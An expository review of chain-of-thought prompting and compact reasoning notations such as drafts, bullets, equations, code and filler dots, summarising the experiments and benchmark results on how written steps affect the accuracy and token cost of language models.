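# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Compact Notations for Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models

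## Free-form reasoning and its shorter alternatives

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This often lets the model solve multi-step problems that it would get wrong if it answered immediately. The steps are usually ordinary sentences, a style known as free-form chain-of-thought. Writing full sentences takes longer and costs more, because a model produces text one piece at a time and providers charge by length. Researchers have therefore tried compact notations, which are shorter written forms of the steps, such as drafts of a few words, bullets, equations, arrows, invented symbols or program code. The main question about these notations is whether the model still gets the answer right. A second is whether a reader can still tell how the model reached its answer.

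### Tokens and written steps

Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. A token can be a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. In English, one token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Individual words vary a lot. "Trumpet" is a single token in the middle of a sentence, while "flugelhorn" takes four, according to Cook (2025) in *The difference between tokens and words*. A program called a tokenizer splits the text, and different models use different tokenizers.

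To generate text, a model computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. These generated tokens are called output tokens, and they account for most of the cost and delay of a response.

The model passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how much computation it can do before producing that token. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, suggested that this is part of why models struggle with long calculations, since a model that answers immediately has to fit the whole problem into one pass. Writing steps first gives the model more passes and a place to store the intermediate values and facts that later steps need. Once the model has written "90 litres", that text is part of the input for every later token, so the model can look it up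 instead of working it out again. Nye and colleagues also hoped that small errors would build up less, because a written digit is a definite value rather than an imprecise internal estimate.

### Where written steps came from

Nye and colleagues called the space for this working a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily as they got larger. The method also worked without extra training. When a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) was given four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial, its accuracy on new ones rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. These scratchpads contained digits, carries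 and variable values but almost no sentences, so terse notation is at least as old as free-form reasoning.

Researchers were also training models on solutions written in ordinary language. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a 6-billion-parameter model on school math problems with worked solutions. It solved 20.6% of the test problems, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give just the final answer.

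Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then got models to reason sentence by sentence without further training. They put worked examples, called exemplars, in the prompt to show the model how to write its steps. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The exemplar says that two cans of three make 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11. The model imitates this pattern on the next question. With eight such exemplars, Google's PaLM model (540 billion parameters) solved 56.9% of the same school problems, up from 17.9%. Most models under 10 billion parameters did worse with the steps than without them, often because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues also tried having models write only an equation before the answer, which helped little on these problems.

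Prompting with exemplars is few-shot prompting, and prompting with instructions alone is zero-shot. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the exemplars were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, then fed that reasoning back with a second prompt asking for the answer. Their results for one OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-002, on Cobbe and colleagues' problems separate the effect of exemplars from the effect of steps:

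| | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Eight exemplars | 15.6% | 48.7% |

Most of the gain came with the steps. Exemplars added 5 points without steps and 8 with them.

Scratchpads and chain-of-thought share the same mechanism, since in both, later tokens depend on earlier ones in the text. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, still treats them as separate methods because a scratchpad deliberately stores values for reuse, while a chain of thought only mentions them along the way. That is a fair description of their layouts.

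### One problem in five notations

Suppose a full tank holds 240 litres. It drains at 15 litres a minute for 6 minutes, then refills at 10 litres a minute until it is three-quarters full. How long does the refill take? In full sentences, a model might write:

```
The tank starts with 240 litres.
It drains at 15 litres a minute for 6 minutes, so it loses 15*6 = 90 litres.
That leaves 240-90 = 150 litres.
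Three-quarters of 240 litres is 0.75*240 = 180 litres.
So the tank must gain 180-150 = 30 litres.
At 10 litres a minute, the refill takes 30/10 = 3 minutes.
```

As bullets:

```
- Drained: 15*6 = 90 litres
- Left in tank: 240-90 = 150 litres
- Target: 0.75*240 = 180 litres
- Still needed: 180-150 = 30 litres
- Refill time: 30/10 = 3 minutes
```

As drafts of at most five words a step:

```
15*6 = 90 drained; 240-90 = 150 left; target 0.75*240 = 180; 180-150 = 30 short; 30/10 = 3 minutes
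```

As equations only:

```
15*6 = 90; 240-90 = 150; 0.75*240 = 180; 180-150 = 30; 30/10 = 3
```

And as code, in the language Python:

```
volume = 240 - 15*6
target = 0.75*240
print((target - volume) / 10)
```

The token counts below are for o200k_base, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were done by hand, based on the splitting rule in the source code of a tokenizer library on docs.rs and the assumption that each common word is one token. They could be off by a few tokens.

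| Notation | Calculations written out | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 5 | 95 |
| Bullets | 5 | 65 |
| Five-word drafts | 5 | 45 |
| Equations only | 5 | 40 |
| Code | 3 lines, no results | 30 |

Aytes, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Sketch-of-Thought*, write a model's response as a list, [s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, a], where each s is a reasoning step and a is the answer. The length of the reasoning is the sum of the lengths of the steps. A "shorter" notation can shorten each step, reduce the number of steps m, or write the steps in different symbols.

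Going from sentences to bullets to drafts mostly cuts the number of words per step. The five calculations and their order stay the same, while the token count falls by about half. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) aim for this kind of saving in *Chain of Draft* by asking a model to keep each step to five words.

Going from drafts to equations removes the remaining words and leaves only mathematical symbols. On this problem, that saves about five tokens, one for each label. Other notations add their own symbols. For example, a model using Aytes and colleagues' method finds the currency used in Seoul by writing "#Seoul → #South Korea → Won". Symbols can take more tokens than words, even when they look shorter. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) lists "2 + 2 = 4" as seven tokens in o200k_base, because the space before a digit becomes a separate token, while "Two plus two is four"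 should take five.

Fewer steps is a different kind of saving. All five equations fit into one:

```
(0.75*240 - (240 - 15*6)) / 10 = 3
```

This takes about 20 tokens, half as many as the separate equations. But 90, 150, 180 and 30 have all disappeared from the page. After the last equals sign the model has to produce the 3 without having written down any of the values it depends on, which is the difficulty that written steps were supposed to remove. The Python version leaves those values out as well, but there an interpreter (the program that runs the code) can do the arithmetic.

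Experiments often change several of these things at once. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with a boy who has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left. Their free-form answer takes six numbered steps. Their draft, "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8", uses fewer steps and fewer words per step, and adds an algebraic unknown. If two such answers differed in accuracy, we couldn't tell from that comparison alone which change was responsible.

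### Reasoning models

In the methods above, the model writes out steps because the prompt asks for them. A reasoning model is instead trained to produce a long reasoning trace before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. OpenAI's o1 models brought this to paying developers in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison wrote that their most interesting feature was the "reasoning tokens", which users pay for but cannot see.

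Hidden reasoning of this kind is now normal. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and the user can get a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement. Many Claude models return no reasoning text unless the user asks for the summary, and the user cannot turn reasoning off on several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

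Xu et al. and Aytes et al. both ran their main comparisons on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which write their steps in the open, so a researcher can count every token and see whether the model followed the five-word limit. When the trace is hidden, the researcher can still get the token count but can't check whether the model reasoned in compact notation. The model may have written several pages of ordinary sentences before showing the user three short equations.

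### The recurring benchmarks

A handful of test sets come up again and again in this research:

- GSM8K is the set of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues built, each needing between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from a larger set called MATH, at competition difficulty and in seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus, as *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes it.
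- MMLU-Pro Math is the mathematics portion of MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 questions from more than a dozen disciplines.
- BIG-bench is a large collaborative collection of tasks. The two that matter most here ask a model to work out a date from a short description and to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest with two papers of 15 problems each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which, as *USA* (2026) notes, makes marking unambiguous.

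Current models have largely solved GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that a model passed 90% on GSM8K about three years after its release, that OpenAI's o1 reached near-perfect accuracy on MATH in December 2024, and that xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME almost as soon as the problems were available. By April 2026, leading models were near-perfect on AIME problems in general, according to *Riemann-Bench* (2026). Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the first perfect AI score at the harder International Mathematical Olympiad in July.

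The two BIG-bench tasks left little room for improvement even for 2024 models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 90.2% on dates and 95.9% on sport when writing full sentences. MMLU-Pro seems to have the most room left. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that leading models score above 87% on the full set, though that figure covers every subject, not only mathematics.

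GSM8K also contains flawed questions. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% had serious errors, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that judged 42% invalid. The two figures almost certainly measure different things. GPT-4o gets 95.4% of GSM8K right when it writes full sentences, so either most of the flawed questions can still be answered as expected, or models were trained on many of the answers. Either way, a difference of a point or two between notations on GSM8K is weak evidence that one is better. Larger differences are easier to trust, and they mostly come from older or smaller models, which still get more of these problems wrong.

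## What the written steps contribute to the answer

Researchers have two main explanations for why written steps help. One is that later steps can use the values and facts written in earlier ones. The other is that each extra token gives the model another pass of computation before it answers. If so, the content of the tokens would matter little, and a row of dots might work as well as a sentence. Both explanations could be partly true.

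The content and computation accounts make different predictions about compact notation. The tank problem takes about 95 tokens in full sentences and 40 as separate equations, and both versions contain the same five results. The content account predicts similar accuracy for both, as long as the missing words held nothing the model needed. The computation account predicts lower accuracy for the equations, and that adding 55 meaningless tokens would restore it. Both accounts predict lower accuracy for the single 20-token equation, which is short and omits most of the results.

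### The first ablations

Wei and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method to find out whether it matters. In one, the exemplars showed a single equation before the answer. In another, they showed a row of dots, one for each character in that equation, which gave the model extra tokens without any content. A third put the reasoning after the answer. If exemplars with reasoning only help the model recall relevant knowledge, this order should work too. One of the researchers also rewrote the exemplars in a more concise style. These are the results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems:

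| What the exemplars show | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| One equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Concise sentences, then answer | 11.1% | 59.6% |
| Full sentences, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

Writing dots before the answer did no better than answering immediately, and neither did writing the reasoning after the answer. These results favour the view that the content of the written steps improves the answer, although the test with dots was weak. Nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots, and it wrote only one for each character in the equation, which is usually fewer than the number of tokens in a full explanation.

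The concise exemplars lowered accuracy by 3 points on GSM8K and raised it by almost 2 on MAWPS. With full-length exemplars written by two other people, accuracy on GSM8K was 15.5% and 17.6%, so the choice of writer mattered about as much as the concise style.

### Why equations alone failed

Writing only an equation helped on MAWPS but not on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues attribute this to GSM8K questions being too hard for the model to translate directly into mathematics. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. When LaMDA wrote its reasoning in sentences, it calculated that 4 × 1.25 = 5 and that the total was 9. When it wrote only an equation, it produced "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6", taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. It also got the arithmetic wrong, because the expression equals 9, which is coincidentally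 the right answer.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, found the same failure in the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. They edited the exemplars one component at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K:

| Exemplars | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 10.1% |
| Equations without words | 10.0% |
| Words without equations | 21.5% |
| Words with wrong equations | 24.4% |
| Words and equations, with Greek letters for numbers | 25.7% |
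| Words and equations | 27.4% |

Most of the benefit came from the words, and the errors PaLM made when it wrote only equations suggest why. Asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have, it wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17. When it wrote sentences, it first stated that each dog has 4 legs and each bird has 2, which the question leaves out. Asked how much a crocodile grows in 13 years if it grows 8 inches in 4, and again using only an equation, it wrote 8 * 13 = 104 and skipped the yearly rate.

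Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put Greek letters and wrong equations only in the exemplars, and the model still wrote its own steps for each new question. Their results therefore do not show that content is unimportant. An exemplar can show a useful layout even if its sums are wrong. False content did more harm when the exemplar also had to show what the task was. On the BIG-bench sport questions, wrong exemplars cut accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%, below the 71.1% the model reached without steps.

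Both equation-only experiments are flawed as tests of compact notation because they removed the intermediate results along with the words. In one of Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's exemplars, a boy with five toys gets two more from each parent. The full version includes the intermediate result, 4 more toys, before adding 5 + 4. The equation-only version, "5 + (2 * 2) = 9", omits the 4. A list of short equations, each with its own result, might have done better.

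The closest evidence on newer models comes from Wang and Reid's *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026). They gave six open models GSM8K questions along with terse worked steps, close to bare equations and averaging 19 words, that stopped just short of the answer. Accuracy was 5 to 73 points higher than when the models answered directly, reaching 97% for Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 48% for the older Mistral-7B. Newer models can therefore make good use of equations. However, another model had derived these steps from the correct solutions, so the tested models did not have to translate the words into mathematics, which is where LaMDA and PaLM went wrong.

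Training is another way around the problem. *Small Language Models are Equation Reasoners* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that reasoning in equations alone improved arithmetic in very small models such as T5-Tiny. Their explanation is that ordinary language offers too many ways to say the same thing for models that small.

### Longer exemplars

The best-known evidence that reasoning length matters comes from Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 add steps to a set of exemplars, then prompted GPT-3.5 with the longer versions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.8% to 78.8%. Adding "you must think more steps" to a zero-shot prompt raised it from 64.1% to 76.1%. When they instead told GPT-4 to merge pairs of sentences in the exemplars without losing any information, accuracy fell to about the zero-shot level. Exemplars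 containing a mistake still worked well on arithmetic. Jin and colleagues concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than whether it is correct.

The experiments don't clearly separate length from content. The added steps included restating the current values, writing an equation and checking the answer, which could all help for reasons other than length. The reported scores also use whichever number of steps worked best on each dataset. Even so, longer exemplars slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words (from 73.5% to 71.2%).

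The evidence from wrong exemplars is even weaker. In Jin and colleagues' example, the faulty line is "10 + 8 = 48", and the next sentence gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. On problems about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, where each step depends on the one before, they found that a single wrong step often broke the whole chain.

### Dots in place of steps

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested the computation account more directly by training a small model (34 million parameters) on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit sequences, and the model has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because 1+7+2 and 0+3+7 both end in zero. On lists of 12 three-digit sequences, the model scored 66%, close to guessing, when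 it answered immediately, and 100% with a row of dots before the answer.

Dots work here because the puzzle splits into parts that don't depend on each other. The model can add one pair of sequences at the position of each dot, then look for a third sequence that completes any of the pairs. Most word problems aren't like this. In the tank problem, the model needs the 90 before it can find the 150, and the 150 before it can find the 30. At each dot, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can build on one another. Once the model writes "90", that number goes back in at the bottom layer, and all the layers are available for the calculations that follow. Pfau and colleagues argue formally that a model of this type can't solve some problems with any number of dots (up to a polynomial in the length of the input),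 but can solve them with a long enough chain of written steps.

The small model also needed written steps in its training to learn to use the dots. Half of its training examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%. Written examples in which each step depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use the dots either.

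In 2023, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler of this kind. Many newer models do, without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer fairly easy competition problems with no written reasoning. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the question five times had about the same effect. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers 13 frontier models and reports the largest gains for Gemini 3 and Claude Opus and no significant gain for GLM-5. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*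 (2025) reports that smaller models can also benefit, with gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions.

So Wei and colleagues' result for dots no longer holds in general, and extra tokens let many current models do some useful computation. But on Greenblatt's competition problems, filler helped much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 gained 6 points from filler and about 45 from reasoning, which took it to 90.6%, though with a budget of 12,000 tokens.

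The models also seem to use filler differently from written steps. Brauer and colleagues read intermediate values from DeepSeek V3's internal states as it solved the systems of equations. With dots, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) reports the same timing for written arithmetic. We would expect this under the content account, in which the model works out one result, writes it and moves on to the next.

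### Short and long answers with the same plan

Wang and Reid show that comparing the accuracy of long and short answers sampled from one model is a misleading way to test whether length matters, because a model tends to write more when an attempt is going badly. Its long answers therefore include a disproportionate share of its failures. For one version of Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, which could be misread as evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes.

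To remove this effect, they sampled each model repeatedly on the same question and looked for pairs of answers that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model acting as judge read both answers with the numbers hidden and decided whether the plans matched. The models had written both answers themselves, so nothing was rewritten. Wang and Reid then subtracted the accuracy of the short answers from that of the long ones. They did this for 25 models on MATH-500, with these pooled results:

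| Models | Gain from the longer answer | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 points | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 points | −1.6 to +2.3 |

For the independently trained models, including Qwen3, Magistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss, extra length made almost no difference once the plan was the same. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, did gain a little. Other developers' models with the same base and training recipe did not, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a quirk of the R1-Distill models. On GSM8K, some models without reasoning training gained more, including Mistral-7B with 7.9 points.

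Wang and Reid also used a labelling model, which wasn't shown which answers were correct, to sort the surplus text into ten categories. Restating or elaborating on a step was no more common when the longer answer won than when it lost, but checking was more common. In the DeepSeek models, the winning answers more often verified a result or substituted it back into the problem. Verification was also more common among the wins of the independently trained models. A notation that cuts restatement should therefore be fairly safe, while one that also discourages checking might not be.

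The result depends heavily on the judge, because on MATH-500 its verdict was the only evidence that two plans matched. Wang and Reid repeated the judging with Claude Opus 4.8 on 6,065 pairs. The result was −0.7 points for the independently trained models and +3.2 for the DeepSeek models, so the main contrast remained. For the models without reasoning training, it changed from +0.4 to −2.4, which makes their result on MATH-500 hard to interpret. Both answers in a pair were in the model's usual style, so the test compares wordy prose with less wordy prose and provides little evidence about compact notation such as equations or symbols.

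### The same calculations in different words

In their second test, which is closer to compact notation, Wang and Reid had a model rewrite a model's reasoning in a concise form and a verbose form. The concise form of one problem is "6 + 8 = 14", "14 - 5 = 9" and an unfinished "9 * 2 =". The verbose form explains in sentences that a boy has six toys, gets eight more, gives five away and then doubles what is left. To check that the content was the same, they represented the reasoning as a graph, with a node for each calculation and a link between calculations when one used the other's result. The two rewrites were supposed to have the same graph.

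The numbers in the rewrite were then replaced with placeholders so that the model couldn't copy the answer. The prompt contained the original question, the rewrite and the words "The answer is", which the model had to complete. The test covered four models and eight benchmarks.

Verbose rewrites usually helped, typically by 1 to 4 points. They improved scores in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark under at least one of two methods for checking that the rewrites were equivalent. That count is generous, because 20 of the combinations were tested under both methods and only 12 of those improved under both. Effects were much larger on some tasks. Verbose text raised OLMo-2-7B's score by 27.6 points on joining last letters but lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 20.6 points on coin flips.

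With harsher redaction, the advantage of verbose text on arithmetic grew by a median factor of 3.24. Removing the numbers from "6 + 8 = 14" leaves only a plus sign and an equals sign, while the sentence still describes a boy acquiring some toys and giving others away. The words evidently carry information of their own. But equations normally keep their numbers, so this comparison is unfair to compact notation, as is the 1-to-4-point gain, to a lesser degree. Wang and Reid treat the larger figure as a stress test.

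Three other limits apply to these rewrites:

- The main judge of equivalence agreed only moderately with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Its agreement score was 0.586, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other checking method, an algorithm, rejected verbose rewrites more often than concise ones, while the judge did the opposite.
- The rewrites didn't resemble what the models would have written. In a pilot with 335 verbose rewrites, the model being tested rejected the first token every time.
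- Three of the four models were from the Qwen family, as were the judge and one of the rewriters.

In the separate experiment with 19-word worked steps, where the numbers stayed visible, Wang and Reid padded the terse steps to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, and only Mistral-7B clearly gained. Real explanations of similar length, about 139 words, beat the padded steps on all six models, by 2 to 25 points. Wang and Reid conclude that filler recovers none of the benefit of verbose text. The results support this for five of the six models, but they didn't test filler with the numbers hidden, where the benefit of verbose text was largest.

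In this experiment, replacing one correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. Jin and colleagues had found that errors in arithmetic exemplars hardly mattered, but those exemplars were about other problems, while here the model was relying on the faulty step to answer the question.

How much the extra words helped depended on the model. Going from the terse steps to explanations of about 285 words raised accuracy by 33 points for Mistral-7B but only 2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was already at 97%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, the longer explanations made two of the four models tested slightly worse. Wang and Reid also shortened a model's own reasoning from about 300 words to 27 while keeping the calculations, and found no detectable loss of accuracy across 300 cases. In that test the model read a short version of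 reasoning it had already done at length, which is easier than solving the problem in 27 words from the start.

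## Drafts of a few words per step

Chain of Draft (Xu et al., February 2025) is among the simplest compact notations to try because it needs only a short instruction and a few examples. It is based on how people work on paper, where they often write down a few key results instead of explaining every step. If later steps mainly need those results, accuracy should barely fall.

### The prompt and its five-word limit

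The prompt has two parts. The first is an instruction, reprinted in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), that tells the model to reason in steps but write only "a minimum draft" of each one, in no more than five words. The model should then give its answer after four hash signs, so that a program can find it.

The second part is a set of exemplars. For free-form reasoning, Xu and colleagues used those Wei and colleagues published in 2022. For Chain of Draft, they wrote a short draft for each exemplar by hand. The two prompts therefore differ in both the instruction and the exemplars.

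Xu and colleagues describe the word limit as a general guideline, and nothing enforces it, so a step that runs to ten words stays in the response. It's also unclear what counts as a word. One step in their lollipop example, "x = 20 - 12 = 8", has seven items if every number and symbol counts. In practice, the instruction sets a rough level of terseness, and the exemplars illustrate it.

There is also no limit on the number of steps. The tank problem takes five drafts, and a problem with twenty calculations could take twenty. The drafts for the tank problem take about 45 tokens, so a model limited to 25 tokens for the whole answer would have to skip or merge calculations and would lose some intermediate results. Xu and colleagues also object to total budgets because the right total varies from problem to problem, so the model needs an extra call to estimate it, and because models often overshoot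 a total that is too tight. A limit per step avoids both problems, but it doesn't stop a model from writing too few steps.

### Results on four tasks

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using versions from mid-2024. These were flagship models in early 2025 but are far behind the best models now. The figures in brackets are average output tokens:

| Task | Model | Answer only | Full sentences | Drafts |
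|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 95.4% (205) | 91.1% (44) |
| GSM8K | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) |
| Dates | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 90.2% (76) | 88.1% (30) |
| Dates | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 87.0% (173) | 89.7% (31) |
| Sport | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 95.9% (29) | 98.3% (15) |
| Sport | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.6% | 93.2% (189) | 97.3% (14) |
| Coin flips | GPT-4o | 73.2% | 100% (52) | 100% (17) |
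| Coin flips | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 100% (135) | 100% (19) |

On GSM8K, drafts kept most of the benefit of written steps. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 38 points over answering immediately, compared with 42 points for full sentences. But both models made about twice as many mistakes with drafts as with full sentences. The error rate rose from 4.6% to 8.9% for GPT-4o and from 4.2% to 8.6% for Claude. A gap of more than 4 points on two models from different companies is hard to attribute to flawed questions.

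The other tasks need less written reasoning. The sport questions mostly require a model to recall which sport a player plays and which sport an event belongs to. A few words can hold both facts, and both models scored higher with drafts than with full sentences. The coin-flip questions, which Xu and colleagues generated themselves, describe four people who each either flip a coin or leave it alone, so the model only has to track which side is up. Both models scored 100% with either style, so this task was too easy to show a difference. On the date questions, GPT-4o scored 2 points lower with drafts, while Claude scored almost 3 points higher.

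Responses also came back faster on GSM8K, where the average time fell from 4.2 to 1.0 seconds for GPT-4o and from 3.1 to 1.6 seconds for Claude. Claude's token count fell by almost 80%, but its time fell by only about half because even an answer with no reasoning steps took it 0.9 seconds.

### Where the 7.6% comes from

Xu and colleagues say in their abstract that drafts match or surpass free-form reasoning while using "as little as only 7.6% of the tokens". That figure comes from a single result, Claude on the sports questions, where the average response fell from 189.4 tokens to 14.3.

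The 7.6% figure is low mainly because Claude's free-form answers were unusually long. GPT-4o received the same exemplars and wrote only 29 tokens per question in full sentences. The two models' drafts were almost the same length, at 14 and 15 tokens. If Claude's full-sentence answers had been as short as GPT-4o's, its drafts would have used about 50% as many tokens as those answers.

In the other seven combinations of task and model, drafts used between 14% and 52% of the tokens that full sentences used. They used about 21% on GSM8K, which was also where both models lost accuracy. Drafts matched full sentences on some tasks and used 7.6% of the tokens in one combination, but applying these two results together to mathematics would overstate how well drafts work there.

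### No exemplars, or a small model

Xu and colleagues also report two situations where drafts work much less well, both on GSM8K. In the first, they removed the exemplars and left only the instruction. In the second, they used models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, including one that their employer, Zoom, had built. Token counts are again in brackets:

| Model | Answer only | Full sentences | Drafts |
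|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no exemplars | 56.9% | 94.8% (278) | 84.4% (76) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no exemplars | 61.9% | 90.4% (249) | 65.5% (74) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.7% | 32.5% (141) | 24.2% (75) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.2% | 59.1% (236) | 43.1% (41) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9% | 70.7% (195) | 52.5% (98) |
| Zoom's 2.3B model | 5.9% | 77.7% (129) | 50.9% (56) |

Drafts did worst in the paper when Claude wrote them without exemplars, scoring only 3.6 points higher than answers with no steps. Adding exemplars raised Claude's score by 26 points when it wrote drafts but only 5 when it wrote sentences. GPT-4o's score rose by 7 points with drafts and by less than 1 with sentences.

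Claude's drafts were almost twice as long without exemplars as with them (74 tokens against 40), so extreme brevity can't be the reason. The content of the longer drafts was probably less useful. A five-word step can name a calculation, as in "find litres drained", or give its result, as in "15*6 = 90 drained", and only the result saves the model work later. The instruction allows either, but a handwritten exemplar shows the model which one to write.

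The small models also lost more than the large ones. With drafts, they kept 63% to 73% of the improvement that full sentences gave over answering immediately, while GPT-4o and Claude kept 86% to 90% when they had exemplars. Zoom's own model lost the most, 27 points.

### Does training on short reasoning help?

Xu and colleagues suspect that both failures occur because training data contains a lot of step-by-step explanation and very few terse drafts, so models don't write good drafts unless they are given examples. If they are right, training a model on short reasoning should remove most of the loss.

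In *SketchThinker-R1*, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng (2026) trained models to reason this way about questions with images. They took 20,000 questions with long worked reasoning and had GPT-5 rewrite each solution as a short numbered list of key steps, called a sketch. After fine-tuning a model on the sketches, they trained a second model to tell sketches from ordinary reasoning. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions. Half of the reward was for the correct answer, 40% for following the required layout and 10% for reasoning that the second model classified as a sketch.

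They compared this with a model that had ordinary reasoning training, and with the same ordinary model prompted to use Chain of Draft. These are the results for the versions with 7 billion parameters, with average reasoning tokens in brackets:

| Benchmark | Ordinary reasoning | Prompted for drafts | Trained on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (many subjects) | 61.0% (182) | 58.9% (86) | 62.8% (64) |
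| MathVision (mathematics) | 31.0% (221) | 27.4% (85) | 31.7% (66) |
| VisuLogic (visual logic) | 27.6% (240) | 26.5% (95) | 27.8% (56) |
| PhyX (physics) | 46.7% (225) | 42.2% (85) | 48.6% (75) |

Prompting for drafts lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, while training on sketches used fewer tokens without lowering accuracy, as Xu and colleagues' explanation predicts. The results for the 3-billion-parameter version fit that explanation less well. On MathVision, this version scored 26.9% with ordinary reasoning, 22.7% when prompted for drafts and 25.3% after training on sketches, so training recovered only part of the loss.

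The quality of the sketches mattered too. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them instead of GPT-5, the trained 7B model scored 59.1% on MMMU, below the 61.0% for ordinary reasoning and about the same as prompting. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from how well GPT-5 chose what to keep, not just from the 7B model getting used to short reasoning.

A much larger experiment had less favourable results. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct reasoning traces from each of two large models and used two other models to shorten them to between 9% and 21% of their original length. It then trained smaller models, with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, on either the full or the shortened traces. The models trained on shortened traces wrote 3 to 19 times less, but those trained on full traces were more accurate in all 14 combinations of source model, trained model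 and training method. Even with the better of the two shortened sets, accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower.

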